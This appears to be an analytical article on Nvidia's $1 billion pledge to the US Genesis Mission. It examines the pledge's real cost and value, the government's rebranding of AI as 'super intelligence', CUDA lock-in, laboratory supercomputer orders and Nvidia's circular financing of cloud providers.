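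The accord is about safety. Its signatories promised four layers of oversight for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The layers appear to be:

- controls inside the company
- audits by the company's own staff
- audits by outsiders
- supervision by the board of directors

Each layer is meant to check the one before it. If a development team skips a safety test to meet a deadline, an internal auditor should notice. If managers pressure the internal auditor, an outside auditor can still report the problem to the board, which can overrule the managers. How well this works depends on who chooses the outside auditors, what they are allowed to see and whether they can publish their findings.

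No part of the accord is legally binding, as Kanchwala noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, but the White House was also considering whether to make the accord binding.

Oversight of this kind suits companies that train frontier models. Nvidia publishes models, but its main business is selling chips to the other signatories, so it probably has less to do under the accord than OpenAI or Anthropic. Nothing indicates that the accord deals with research funding. Nvidia's pledge to science came nine days later and is separate.

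### A definition for Congress

Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose wording for a law defining SI and to consider whether that definition should replace the current one for AI.

It is unclear whether Kratsios met the deadline. Giella, writing on 6 December, explained the term with the existing definition and mentioned no new one. Kratsios may have sent a draft to the president or to Congress without publishing it, or he may be late. Either way, the existing definition applies until Congress passes a new one.

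The wording matters because Congress has tied programmes to it. The chapter of the U.S. Code (2024) that defines AI also contains the legal basis for a DOE research programme in AI. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, also predicts effects on the CHIPS and Science Act and on the laws behind AI research at the National Science Foundation. Little would change if Congress only swapped the words, but if it adopted something like Bostrom's definition and applied it to these programmes, the protein model and nearly everything else the Genesis Mission funds would no longer qualify.

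Wiley's lawyers looked for clues in Kratsios's speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He talked about economic growth and scientific discovery, and argued that governments should avoid new international structures that might hold back innovation. The lawyers thought these points would probably form the basis of his proposal. That seems plausible for the policies around the definition, but the points give little idea of where he would draw the line between SI and ordinary software.

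### How agencies and politicians reacted

Giella found that federal agencies have mostly complied, but not consistently. The State Department describes Pax Silica, its AI supply chain initiative, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times further down the same page. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary AI standards, said on its website that it was still updating its communications.

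DOE has the same problem with the Genesis Mission. Half of the 12 large projects it announced on the day of Nvidia's pledge have "AI" in their names, and renaming them now would break some of the acronyms, such as AXIS (AI-extended Interfacial Separations). The teams had to apply by May, four months before the order, so they could hardly have known about it.

On 30 September, the day after Trump signed his order, California Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Both orders can stand because they bind different governments, although Giella wrote that Newsom's directly contradicts Trump's. The differing terms inconvenience people who deal with both governments. Wiley's lawyers raised the same concern about companies, because compliance programmes, industry standards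 and state laws all refer to AI.

Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, objected to the new term because he wants to keep "super intelligence" for what it used to describe. He guaranteed on 1 December that from next year Congress would not call AI "SI" unless referring to a large language model that is close to the "high bar of super intelligence" or has reached it. Some of the experts in Terrill (2026), *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, similarly considered the term more aspirational than accurate.

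The best objection to the new name is that a government worried about superintelligence in the older sense now needs another word for it. Trump seemed to mix the two meanings on 4 December, when he said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". Such caution would make little sense for ordinary AI such as a spam filter.

### From science to industry

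The new name is meant to sound like national success, and Huang's statement about the pledge had the same theme. He seems to argue that better tools will keep American scientists ahead, that American industry will lead as a result, and that Americans will get the jobs.

Rivalry with China is a large part of the background. Trump opened the Genesis Mission order, printed in the Federal Register, by saying that America was in "a race for global technology dominance". In a January 2025 order, he had made it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In early October 2026 he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Huang has encouraged the sense of a close contest, saying in November 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind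 America in AI".

It is unclear whether the United States still leads in science overall. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy reported in 2022 that China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers among the most-cited 1% worldwide. Citations are an imperfect measure, partly because Chinese scientists cite one another heavily, and American universities remain very strong. But more computing may help the country catch up in some fields as much as stay ahead in others.

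How much the race matters depends on the field. If a laboratory in Shanghai finds a cancer drug first, American patients can still benefit. Being first matters more for weapons, and for materials that one country can withhold from another. The argument from rivalry is probably weakest for medicine, the first field Huang named.

Evidence supports the link from science to industry. In a well-known 1993 study of patent citations, the economists Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson found that inventors were more likely to cite patents from their own country, and even their own city, than the general distribution of research would predict. Knowledge spreads most easily between people who meet or change jobs locally, which helps explain why the biotechnology industry grew up near the universities of San Francisco and Boston.

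The link often breaks, however. Bell Labs in New Jersey demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but the International Energy Agency found in 2022 that China had more than 80% of the world's capacity at every main stage of making solar panels. China built that capacity with cheap finance, a dense network of suppliers and large investments in factories.

Another example began in the late 1990s, when Intel and other chip companies paid three DOE laboratories to develop a way of printing very fine circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The research succeeded, but the only company that makes the machines is ASML, which is Dutch, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses them to produce Nvidia's most advanced GPUs. Leading the research did not give the United States the factories. It did keep part of the business, since the light sources come from San Diego and Nvidia earns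 enormous sums from designing the chips.

DOE's rule against foreign-led Genesis Mission projects may keep some knowledge in the US for a while. But university scientists normally publish their results, and a company in Shenzhen can read a paper about a new battery material as easily as a company in Texas can. Restricting publication would protect the US lead better, but it would also slow American scientists who build on each other's work.

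### From industry to jobs

An industry can lead the world without employing many people. American manufacturing employed about 19.5 million people at its peak in 1979 and fewer than 13 million in 2025, although its output grew considerably over that period. Automation and foreign competition each explain part of the decline.

Nvidia is an extreme case. It had about 36,000 employees worldwide in early 2025, when it was already one of the most valuable companies in the world. General Motors had more than 600,000 in the United States alone in 1979. Nvidia's suppliers and customers employ many more people because of its chips, but a lot of the manufacturing jobs are in Asia.

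The best evidence on Huang's side concerns the jobs a successful company supports outside its own walls. Well-paid engineers spend money on builders, teachers, doctors and restaurants. The economist Enrico Moretti estimated in *The New Geography of Jobs* (2012) that each new high-tech job in an American city eventually creates about five others there. Later estimates have generally been lower, but they still suggest that a company adds more jobs than those on its own payroll.

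Those gains are local, and because some of the workers would otherwise have had jobs in another city, the national effect is smaller than the sum of the local ones. The effect on jobs is also harder to forecast for AI than for a new drug or battery, because much of AI's commercial appeal is that it can do work companies now pay people to do. If the Genesis Mission leads to a new battery material, the manufacturing jobs will be wherever a company decides to build the factory. Nothing Nvidia has published about the pledge deals with that decision.

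## How much is the $1 billion worth?

The pledge will probably cost Nvidia between $300 million and $650 million before tax, because the company sells its products for about four times what they cost to make. Scientists could get close to $1 billion in value, but only if Nvidia gives them things they need and prices those contributions at what the scientists would otherwise pay. Either way, the sum is small for Nvidia, which made more than that in profit every two days in its latest quarter.

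### The eleven company pledges

Nvidia's $1 billion is 42% of what companies promised the Genesis Mission Consortium at the October summit.

| Company | Main business | Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | $1 billion |
| AMD | AI chips and processors | $500 million |
| OpenAI | AI models | $200 million |
| Anthropic | AI models | $150 million |
| Google | AI models, cloud computing | $150 million |
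| AMP | Computing infrastructure | $100 million |
| Emerald AI | Software that manages data centres' power use | $100 million |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Cloud computing | $50 million |
| Armada | Portable data centres | $50 million |
| Crusoe | Data centres, cloud computing | $50 million |
| Micron | Memory chips | $50 million |

These add up to the $2.4 billion that the White House announced. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, pledged more relative to its profit. Its $500 million is more than a tenth of the profit of about $4 billion it made in 2025, while Nvidia's $1 billion is less than 1% of its profit for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. The comparison is rough, since the two pledges may run for different periods.

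Some of the amounts are unlikely to be cash. Emerald AI, a start-up founded in 2024, had announced less than $50 million in funding by the end of 2025. Unless it has raised far more since, most of its $100 million must be software, at a price that Emerald AI chose.

The $50 million from AWS is easier to picture, because cloud companies have given out credits for years. Under AWS's standard terms for promotional credits, a credit has no cash value, expires on a set date and cannot be transferred. It covers only certain services, and generally not the software that other companies sell through AWS's marketplace. When the credit runs out, AWS charges ordinary prices, including for data still in storage. At 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, AWS's standard rate for many years, a 100-terabyte dataset costs $2,300 a month to store. AWS may have agreed to better terms for the Genesis Mission, but researchers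 who get credits from any of these companies would still need to know when the credits expire and what happens to their data afterwards.

### The rest of the October package

The White House valued the whole October package at more than $6 billion. IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026) gives amounts for seven items.

| Item | Amount | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the Genesis Mission | $2.4 billion | Eleven companies |
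| Virtual models of cells and biological systems | $1.8 billion | National Institutes of Health, DOE, Biohub |
| Scientific computing and workforce training | $1 billion | Universities, industry, state of Georgia |
| X-Labs Consortium, for multidisciplinary research teams | More than $310 million | Industry, philanthropies |
| Competition to build a fault-tolerant quantum computer | $215 million | DOE |
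| Scientific instruments and autonomous laboratories | More than $100 million | National Science Foundation, DOE |
| Genesis Mission Fellowship, for doctoral students | $100 million | Not specified |

The amounts add up to $5.925 billion, $75 million short of $6 billion. Two of them are minimums, which may account for the gap. The $6 billion may instead include the $159 million that DOE awarded to large Genesis Mission projects the same day, which would bring the total to $6.08 billion. The package also includes a nuclear-powered spacecraft and a reactor for the Moon, but IANS gives no amount for either.

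The $6 billion excludes two earlier commitments that the White House mentioned alongside the package: the $5 billion that federal agencies had promised the Genesis Mission by July, and $1.5 billion from the National Science Foundation for independent laboratories. But some of the $6 billion was probably not new. The totals that DOE and Nvidia gave in July and December suggest that about $700 million of the company pledges predate the summit, which would leave a little over $5 billion in new money.

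Some of the support may also be counted twice. The $1 billion item involving Georgia is for computing, and industry is paying part of it. If Nvidia is supplying equipment there as part of its support for universities, that equipment could appear under both headings. IANS does not name the companies, so this is only a possibility.

Only about 5% of the package, $315 million, is clearly federal money. It pays for the quantum competition and for the instruments and autonomous laboratories. Federal agencies will also pay some of the $1.8 billion for virtual cells, sharing the cost with Biohub, the research organisation that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan finance.

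These science initiatives, which the White House called the most ambitious of the century, involve less money than the 2009 economic stimulus law gave the National Institutes of Health alone. That was $10.4 billion, all of it federal.

The regular federal research budget matters far more to scientists than either. It is about $200 billion a year, so Nvidia's pledge, at $200 million a year, would add 0.1%. Kratsios said in July that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). A 1% cut would remove $2 billion in one year, twice what Nvidia has promised over five years.

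### Nvidia's profits and its earlier gifts

In fiscal 2026, which ended in January, Nvidia had revenue of about $216 billion and net income of about $120 billion. An even $200 million a year would be 0.09% of that revenue and 0.17% of that profit. It would be about 1.2% of Nvidia's research spending, which the company put at $17.1 billion for the same year in a fact sheet about its American operations.

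Nvidia is growing so fast that these percentages are already too high. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. That is a profit of about $718 million a day. At this rate, the company earns $200 million in less than seven hours and $1 billion in about 33 hours. It also returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders that quarter through dividends and share buybacks.

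These were Nvidia's first quarterly results since Huang stepped down as chief executive, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is running the company for now. Nvidia has published no schedule or contracts for the pledge, so Kress and her successor will have considerable freedom in how they carry it out.

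The pledge is large compared with Nvidia's earlier gifts to science and education. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a federal programme that gives researchers access to donated and public computing. When it began as a pilot in 2024, Nvidia contributed $30 million in technology over two years, according to Sumability's *U.S. Launches National AI Research Resource to Advance Innovation*. This included software and time on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's cloud service.

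Nvidia then promised $77 million for the open-model project with the Allen Institute for AI, and the National Science Foundation added $75 million, MeriTalk reported. Nvidia also promised $25 million for AI education in schools. Nvidia's three gifts total $132 million, so the new pledge is more than seven times that amount.

Nvidia's profit has also grown sharply since 2024. The NAIRR gift was worth $15 million a year, or 0.05% of the roughly $30 billion a year the company earned at the time. The new pledge of $200 million a year is about 0.08% of profit at the latest quarter's pace. Nvidia is promising 13 times as much per year as it gave NAIRR, but only about one and a half times as large a share of its profit.

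### What the pledge costs Nvidia

Nvidia does not always use "commitment" to mean an expense. Its fact sheet lists a "$500 Billion Manufacturing Commitment" to the United States, which refers to AI equipment it plans to produce there over four years. Other companies run the factories and Nvidia sells the equipment, so the $500 billion is closer to a sales forecast than a budget. If Nvidia has also valued its science pledge at the price of the goods, the pledge will cost the company much less than $1 billion.

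How much lower depends mainly on Nvidia's gross margin, the share of the sales price left after the direct costs of making the product. It was 74.8% in the latest quarter, so equipment Nvidia sells for $100 costs it about $25 to make.

Suppose that Nvidia gives a share *s* of the pledge in kind, valued at list price, and the rest in cash. With a gross margin of *m*, each dollar of goods costs it 1 − *m* dollars, while each dollar of cash costs a full dollar. The total is then

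outlay = $1 billion × [(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *m*)] = $1 billion × (1 − *s* × *m*).

With the current margin, this gives:

| Share given in kind | Outlay over five years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1 billion | $200 million |
| 25% | $813 million | $163 million |
| 50% | $626 million | $125 million |
| 75% | $439 million | $88 million |
| 90% | $327 million | $65 million |
| 100% | $252 million | $50 million |

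Small changes in the margin don't change the result much. Nvidia expects a margin of 71% to 72% in the current quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. At 71.5%, a pledge entirely in kind would cost Nvidia $285 million.

A bigger problem is that the gross margin is an average over everything Nvidia sells. Another copy of a program costs the company almost nothing. An engineer's time costs it a full salary, so if Nvidia values that time at what it pays, the formula should treat it as cash. DGX Cloud is in between, because Nvidia has run much of it on machines in other companies' data centres and has to pay them.

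If the pledge includes staff time, as EconoTimes reported in December, *s* could be well below 100% even if no university receives a cheque. The formula is too simple to justify a single best guess, but a range of 50% to 90% for *s* seems reasonable and gives a cost of $327 million to $626 million.

That range holds only if Nvidia has chips to spare. If customers are waiting for them, giving a chip to a university can mean losing a sale at full price. Let *p* be the fraction of the donated goods that Nvidia would otherwise have sold. The cost then becomes $1 billion × (1 − *s* × *m* × (1 − *p*)). For a pledge entirely in kind, the cost is $252 million if Nvidia loses no sales, $626 million if it would have sold half of the goods, and the full $1 billion if it would have sold all of them.

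Chips do seem scarce. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which suggests it expects to sell far more than it can make today. But I still expect few lost sales, since a customer who can't get a chip in October will often take one in January. Nvidia can also donate older chips, or time on machines it already has. The quantities are tiny in any case, since its data centre business brings in $200 million about every four hours.

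Tax deductions could reduce the cost to Nvidia. The federal tax on company profits is 21%, so a dollar of deductible spending normally saves 21 cents in tax. Since 2026, however, companies can deduct only the part of their charitable gifts that exceeds 1% of their taxable income, a rule Congress introduced in the July 2025 tax law.

Nvidia's operating income was $141 billion in its last two quarters alone, so its threshold is probably more than $2 billion a year. A gift of $200 million would fall far below that and would save no tax unless Nvidia also gives a great deal elsewhere. The company would do better to treat the pledge as an ordinary business expense, which is deductible without a threshold. To do that, it would generally have to expect a commercial return in proportion to what it spends. The deduction would lower the range to between about $260 million and $495 million.

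Nvidia could lower the cost further, or even profit from part of the pledge, by buying shares in the companies it supports. In January 2026 it bought $2 billion of shares in the cloud provider CoreWeave, twice the size of the science pledge, at $87.20 each, according to CoreWeave (2026). If Nvidia supports cloud providers or quantum start-ups in the same way and counts the purchases towards the $1 billion, it may get the money back.

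For example, suppose Nvidia gives 60% of the pledge in kind and 20% in cash, and spends the other 20% on shares. If the shares keep their value, the pledge costs it $351 million. If they double in value, the cost falls to $151 million, and if they become worthless, it rises to $551 million.

Nvidia already seems to make a lot of money from its investments. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, its net income was only $4 billion lower than its operating income, although tax at the 16% to 18% rate it expects for the year should have been more than $10 billion. So it must have had other income of roughly $7 billion to $9 billion, probably mostly from gains on shares in other companies.

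### What researchers could get for it

To researchers, the computing is worth what they would otherwise have had to pay for it, even if the chips were cheap to make. For much of 2025, specialist cloud providers charged about $2 to $3 an hour for an H100, a GPU that Nvidia launched in 2022. Newer GPUs usually cost more per hour but also do more work in that time.

At $3 per GPU-hour, $200 million a year buys about 67 million GPU-hours, equivalent to about 7,600 GPUs running day and night. At $2 it would be 11,400 GPUs, and at $6 only 3,800. For comparison, Solstice, the supercomputer planned for Argonne, is to have 100,000.

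For universities, 7,600 GPUs are still a lot. Training the small language model described earlier, with 7 billion weights, takes about 58,000 GPU-hours. That costs $175,000 at $3 an hour, so $200 million a year would pay to train more than 1,100 such models. The same money divided equally among the 297 Genesis Mission projects would give each about $670,000 of computing a year, roughly as much as the entire federal award for most of the small teams.

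These are upper limits, because they assume that the whole pledge is computing for researchers. If only a third of it is, the 7,600 GPUs become about 2,500. Staff time could still be very useful, especially to a group that has never run a program on hundreds of GPUs, but it is harder to price.

The price Nvidia assigns to an hour of GPU time matters just as much. If it counts an hour as $6 when a university could rent the same GPU elsewhere for $3, it would fully deliver the promised $200 million by providing about 33 million hours. Those hours would cost $100 million elsewhere, so researchers would receive half of what they expected.

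Computing prices also change a lot over five years. An hour on an H100 cost as much as $8 when the chips were scarce in 2023, and less than $3 two years later. If Nvidia promises a fixed dollar value of computing, charged at the market price at the time of use, researchers get more computing whenever prices fall. If it promises a fixed number of hours on particular chips, those hours can lose most of their value by 2031.

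Donated servers could be worth more than credits to universities able to run them. Suppose a GPU costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network. Renting one from a cloud provider all year at $3 an hour costs about $26,000, so after two years of constant use, the donated GPU would have provided more computing than $50,000 in credits would have bought.

The university still has to pay the running costs. A server with eight GPUs that draws 14 kilowatts uses about 123,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $12,000 before cooling, a modest amount for a machine worth $400,000. Finding a room with enough power and cooling, and someone to maintain the machine, is often harder than paying for the electricity.

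Credits are worth as much as cash to some groups. If a laboratory has budgeted $300,000 for cloud computing and receives $200,000 in credits from the same provider, it can usually spend the money it saves on something else, such as salaries. A chemistry group that receives the same credits but had planned to spend only $20,000 on computing can save at most $20,000. The other $180,000 in credits pays for calculations it hadn't considered worth buying. Some of them may prove valuable, but the group would probably rather have hired another chemist for two years.

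## What does Nvidia gain commercially?

Nvidia does not seem to have reported any sales that came from the pledge. It could earn the money back in several ways, most likely through researchers who learn to work on its chips and keep buying them. If the pledge costs Nvidia $327 million to $626 million, and about 75% of sales revenue is gross profit, it would need roughly $440 million to $840 million in extra sales to cover the cost. Its data centre business, which had revenue of $107.6 billion in the latest quarter, brings in that much in 9 to 17 hours.

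Spread over five years, even the higher figure would raise data centre sales by only about 0.04%. That is too small to detect in Nvidia's accounts, so neither the company nor its critics can prove whether the pledge paid off. The useful evidence comes from other parts of Nvidia's business, where the company already uses the same methods on a larger scale.

### Why it is expensive to leave CUDA

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. It lets programmers write kernels, small functions that thousands of GPU threads run at once, in a language much like C++. It also comes with libraries of ready-made kernels for common jobs such as multiplying matrices. CUDA has been free since 2007, but it runs natively only on Nvidia's chips.

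AMD's rival platform, ROCm, includes a language closely modelled on CUDA, and AMD's tools can translate many commands automatically. For example, they change cudaMalloc, the command that reserves memory, to hipMalloc. Other parts of the code are harder to convert. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's main data centre GPUs use groups of 64, so a kernel written for groups of 32 may run slowly on AMD's chips or give wrong answers. Programmers also have to retune code for a different memory system and replace any instructions that exist only on Nvidia's chips.

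Then someone has to check the results. Computers round off numbers, and a different chip may add them in a different order, so two correct runs often disagree in the last digits. In a chaotic simulation, such as a weather forecast, that small difference grows until the two runs look unrelated. A person who knows the science has to decide whether the cause is rounding or a bug.

This protects Nvidia more with small customers than with large ones. If it costs *C* to move a program to another chip, and the owner will spend *H* on computing while the program is in use, the other chip has to be cheaper by at least *C*/*H* for the same performance. Suppose a university group spends $200,000 a year for five years, and the move would take a programmer two years and cost $300,000. The rival's chips then have to be 30% cheaper. For a company that spends billions on chips, $300,000 is negligible. This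 helps explain how Microsoft could adopt AMD's processors and GPUs on a large scale, which Prickett Morgan reported in July (*Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters*, 2026). Switching is harder for small university groups, which are among those the pledge is supposed to help.

Students then take the habit into industry. Academic work has also been valuable to Nvidia. Ian Buck, who now runs its high-performance computing business, was a doctoral student at Stanford when he developed Brook, a GPU programming language that worked on chips from Nvidia and its competitor ATI. Nvidia hired him, and he led the creation of CUDA. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, used CUDA to train an image-recognition network, AlexNet, on two of Nvidia's gaming GPUs. AlexNet won a major competition by a wide margin and convinced much of the field that neural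 networks on GPUs worked.

Neither case shows that Nvidia needs to give anything away. Krizhevsky's supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, told *The New Yorker* that he once recommended Nvidia's cards to a thousand researchers and then asked the company for a free one. Nvidia refused, and the researchers bought the cards anyway. Nvidia counted about 6 million CUDA developers in 2025, so if the pledge trained another 10,000, it would add less than 0.2%. Many of them would have learned CUDA regardless. The gift makes a difference only for students who would otherwise have started on a rival's chips or had no GPUs at all.

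### Porting tools and AI-written code

Switching away from Nvidia is also getting easier. Most AI researchers now write in PyTorch, a free framework that runs kernels suited to the chip in use. AMD's version of PyTorch accepts "cuda" as the device name, so many programs run on AMD's GPUs without changes. Switching may take very little work for a chemist who fine-tunes an existing PyTorch model, but it will take much more for a physicist with 100,000 lines of hand-written CUDA.

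AI coding agents are starting to help the physicist too. Porting suits them because the old program provides correct answers to check against. An agent can translate a kernel, run both versions on the same inputs, fix any differences, then try to make the new version faster. Suppose that reduced the cost of porting in the example from $300,000 to $60,000, with most of the remaining cost going to checking the science. AMD's chips would then have to be only 6% cheaper, instead of 30%, to make up for it.

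There are limits to this. Agents have far more CUDA code to learn from than ROCm code, and they also make it easier to write new CUDA. Nvidia hoped to work with DOE on AI "co-scientists" that generate code for demanding scientific applications, and Nvidia seems unlikely to have them write for AMD. CUDA's licence also forbids users to reverse-engineer its compiled output to run it on other chips. This hinders tools that translate compiled programs, but it does not stop a research group from rewriting its own source code.

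The national laboratories have already shown that large scientific programs can move off Nvidia's chips. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee opened Summit, which had more than 27,000 Nvidia GPUs, in 2018 and later replaced it with Frontier, which uses AMD GPUs. DOE spent $1.8 billion over seven years on the Exascale Computing Project to prepare for Frontier and similar machines. Only part of that went to moving code away from CUDA, since the project also paid for new software and scientific methods. Many laboratory programmers now use software layers such as Kokkos, which let them write a kernel once and compile it for chips from several makers.

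CUDA probably still keeps many university researchers with Nvidia, but the effect is weaker at the laboratories and likely to shrink further before the pledge ends in 2031. Any estimate of how much the pledge adds to this effect would be a guess.

### Sales to the national laboratories

Nvidia's orders from DOE's laboratories are much better documented. In October 2025, Nvidia said seven of its new systems were coming to Argonne and Los Alamos. The table lists the four main ones alongside AMD's two new machines at Oak Ridge.

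| System | Laboratory | Chips | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | No date in the announcement |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | Due in the first half of 2026 |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin processors and GPUs | Full deployment in 2027 and 2028 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD processors and GPUs | Open since November 2026 |
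| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD processors and GPUs | Delivery planned for 2028 |

The two Argonne machines are built mainly for AI. Nvidia (2025) gave their combined speed as 2,200 exaflops, or 2.2 × 10²¹ operations a second. That is 20 petaflops per GPU, which a Blackwell chip reaches only with four-bit numbers. AI models tolerate such low precision, but many physical simulations need 64-bit numbers, which the chip processes hundreds of times more slowly. Researchers are to train models on the machines with Nvidia's Megatron-Core and run them with its TensorRT, so using the systems as planned means adopting more Nvidia software than CUDA alone.

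It is less clear who would pay for Solstice. At $50,000 per GPU, it would cost about $5 billion, or five times the pledge, but the government may pay little of that. Nvidia described Solstice as the product of a new public-private model with "industry investments and use cases", and named Oracle as the partner. Under a similar arrangement with AMD, Reuters reported, the companies supply the machines and the capital, DOE provides the site, and both sides share the computing time. If Solstice works the same way, Oracle would probably buy the GPUs and could sell part of their computing time to its own customers. Nvidia would still make the sale, but to a cloud company it already supplies. Nvidia might also be one of the industry investors, in which case it would be helping to pay for its own chips.

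Mission and Vision look more like ordinary government purchases. Los Alamos put their combined cost at $370 million when it announced them. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) is building them, so Nvidia gets only part of that money. Even the full amount would equal less than eight hours of Nvidia's data centre revenue.

Equinox may be late. On 20 November 2026, Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, called Lux the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, so AMD can say that its system was first. If Amir is right and counted Equinox as a Genesis Mission machine, Equinox was still not in service almost five months after it was due.

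Laboratories may be more valuable to Nvidia as design partners than as customers. Los Alamos has long worked with the company on central processors, which Nvidia started selling much later than GPUs. In an announcement by NNSA (2026), the nuclear weapons agency within DOE, Galen Shipman of Los Alamos said the work focused on "unmet needs" such as high memory bandwidth. Simulations of nuclear weapons depend heavily on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, because the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The first server with Nvidia's new Vera processor was due at Los Alamos for testing in summer 2026.

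By November Nvidia was offering racks of 192 Vera processors to other research centres, with memory bandwidth as a main selling point. The racks are for climate models and other programs that don't use GPUs, a market long dominated by Intel and AMD. The German climate computing centre DKRZ has already chosen Vera for its next supercomputer. Nvidia has not said how much Los Alamos contributed to the design, but this is the clearest case of laboratory work leading towards a product that others buy.

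The pledge cannot have caused any of these orders, which were announced a year earlier. DOE also has good reasons to keep buying from several companies, since a laboratory that could use only Nvidia's chips would have little power to negotiate. A few engineers and some free computing might help Nvidia learn what the laboratories want next, but they are unlikely to decide a contract.

### How backing for a cloud provider returns as orders

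The pledge's support for cloud providers could produce sales more directly. Many of Nvidia's customers are neoclouds, companies that borrow heavily to buy its GPUs and rent out the computing. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* that lenders normally won't cover the whole cost of a data centre, and Nvidia's equity helps to cover the rest.

Borrowing can increase the orders that an equity investment supports. Suppose lenders finance a share *L* of a project, and a share *n* of the total cost goes on Nvidia's products. An equity investment *E* then supports orders of *E* × *n* / (1 − *L*). If lenders cover 80% and Nvidia's products make up 65% of the cost, each dollar of equity supports $3.25 of orders, with a gross profit of about $2.43, and Nvidia also keeps the shares.

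Nvidia's $2 billion investment in CoreWeave would support $6.5 billion of orders on those assumptions. CoreWeave (2026) said it planned to use several generations of Nvidia's technology, including its processors and storage systems, and to build more than 5 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. Nvidia was also to use its financial strength to help CoreWeave get land, power and buildings sooner. In November, TechPowerUp listed CoreWeave among the companies already running Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks.

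It is much harder to show that one caused the other. CoreWeave had built its business on Nvidia's GPUs for years and probably would have bought the new ones anyway. In 2025 Huang estimated that each gigawatt of data centre contained about $35 billion of Nvidia's products, or $175 billion for 5 gigawatts. Nvidia's $2 billion is about 1% of that. The money may have brought some purchases forward or helped CoreWeave borrow on better terms.

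Nvidia also doesn't need much help selling chips while supply is tight, and *'Now, compute is revenue'* (Kelly, 2026) reported in August that supply was still a concern. If the factories are already at their limit, an extra order from CoreWeave takes chips from another customer and adds nothing to total sales.

Nvidia may still care who gets its chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design their own AI chips, so every other large customer makes Nvidia less dependent on companies that would like to stop buying from it. Nvidia's accounts are consistent with this. According to secwatch.observer, sales to AI clouds, industry and other enterprises rose 195% in a year to $47.5 billion, while the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion. The smaller group's share of data centre sales must therefore have grown from about 31% to 44%. That group also includes manufacturers and other businesses,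 so Nvidia's backing of neoclouds can explain only part of the change.

Newer cloud companies have a lot to gain from government work. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle dominate this market, partly because the required security approvals take time and money to obtain. CoreWeave, one of the newer companies, set up a federal business in 2025. If Nvidia used part of the pledge to help such companies win government contracts, agencies would have more suppliers, and more of those suppliers would run on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia may have this in mind, but that is only an inference from the wording of the pledge.

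Nvidia could use the same computers to meet both its science pledge and a promise to CoreWeave. In 2025 it agreed to buy, until 2032, up to $6.3 billion worth of any capacity that CoreWeave failed to sell. If CoreWeave had idle GPUs, Nvidia could pay for them under that agreement and donate the computing time to scientists.

### The dispute over circular financing

Critics call such deals circular financing because Nvidia's money can come back to it as revenue. If Nvidia buys $100 of shares in a cloud company, which spends the $100 on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia reports $100 of sales and owns $100 of shares, although no outside customer has paid anything yet. This is an ordinary investment if people then rent the chips at a good price, but otherwise the shares become worthless and the growth in sales was never real. Nvidia would then lose only the $25 or so in cash that it cost to make the chips,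 but investors who valued Nvidia on its reported sales could lose far more.

Nvidia's purchases of AI companies' stock grew nearly twelvefold in a year and almost matched its spending on share buybacks, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*. An analyst quoted there called the company "double exposed". In a slump, it would sell fewer chips while its shares in the companies that buy them lost value. Those shares were worth $99 billion by October, according to Dina (2026) in *Huang: neocloud demand is 'off the charts'*.

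Guarantees are a bigger risk than shares. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compared Nvidia to a central bank that props up both its customers and the demand for its chips. Of the $170 billion, up to $164.5 billion consists of guarantees and similar commitments, including promises to buy computing capacity and to pay landlords if a data centre's tenant defaults. That figure is a maximum, and Nvidia may never owe most of it if the tenants pay their rent.

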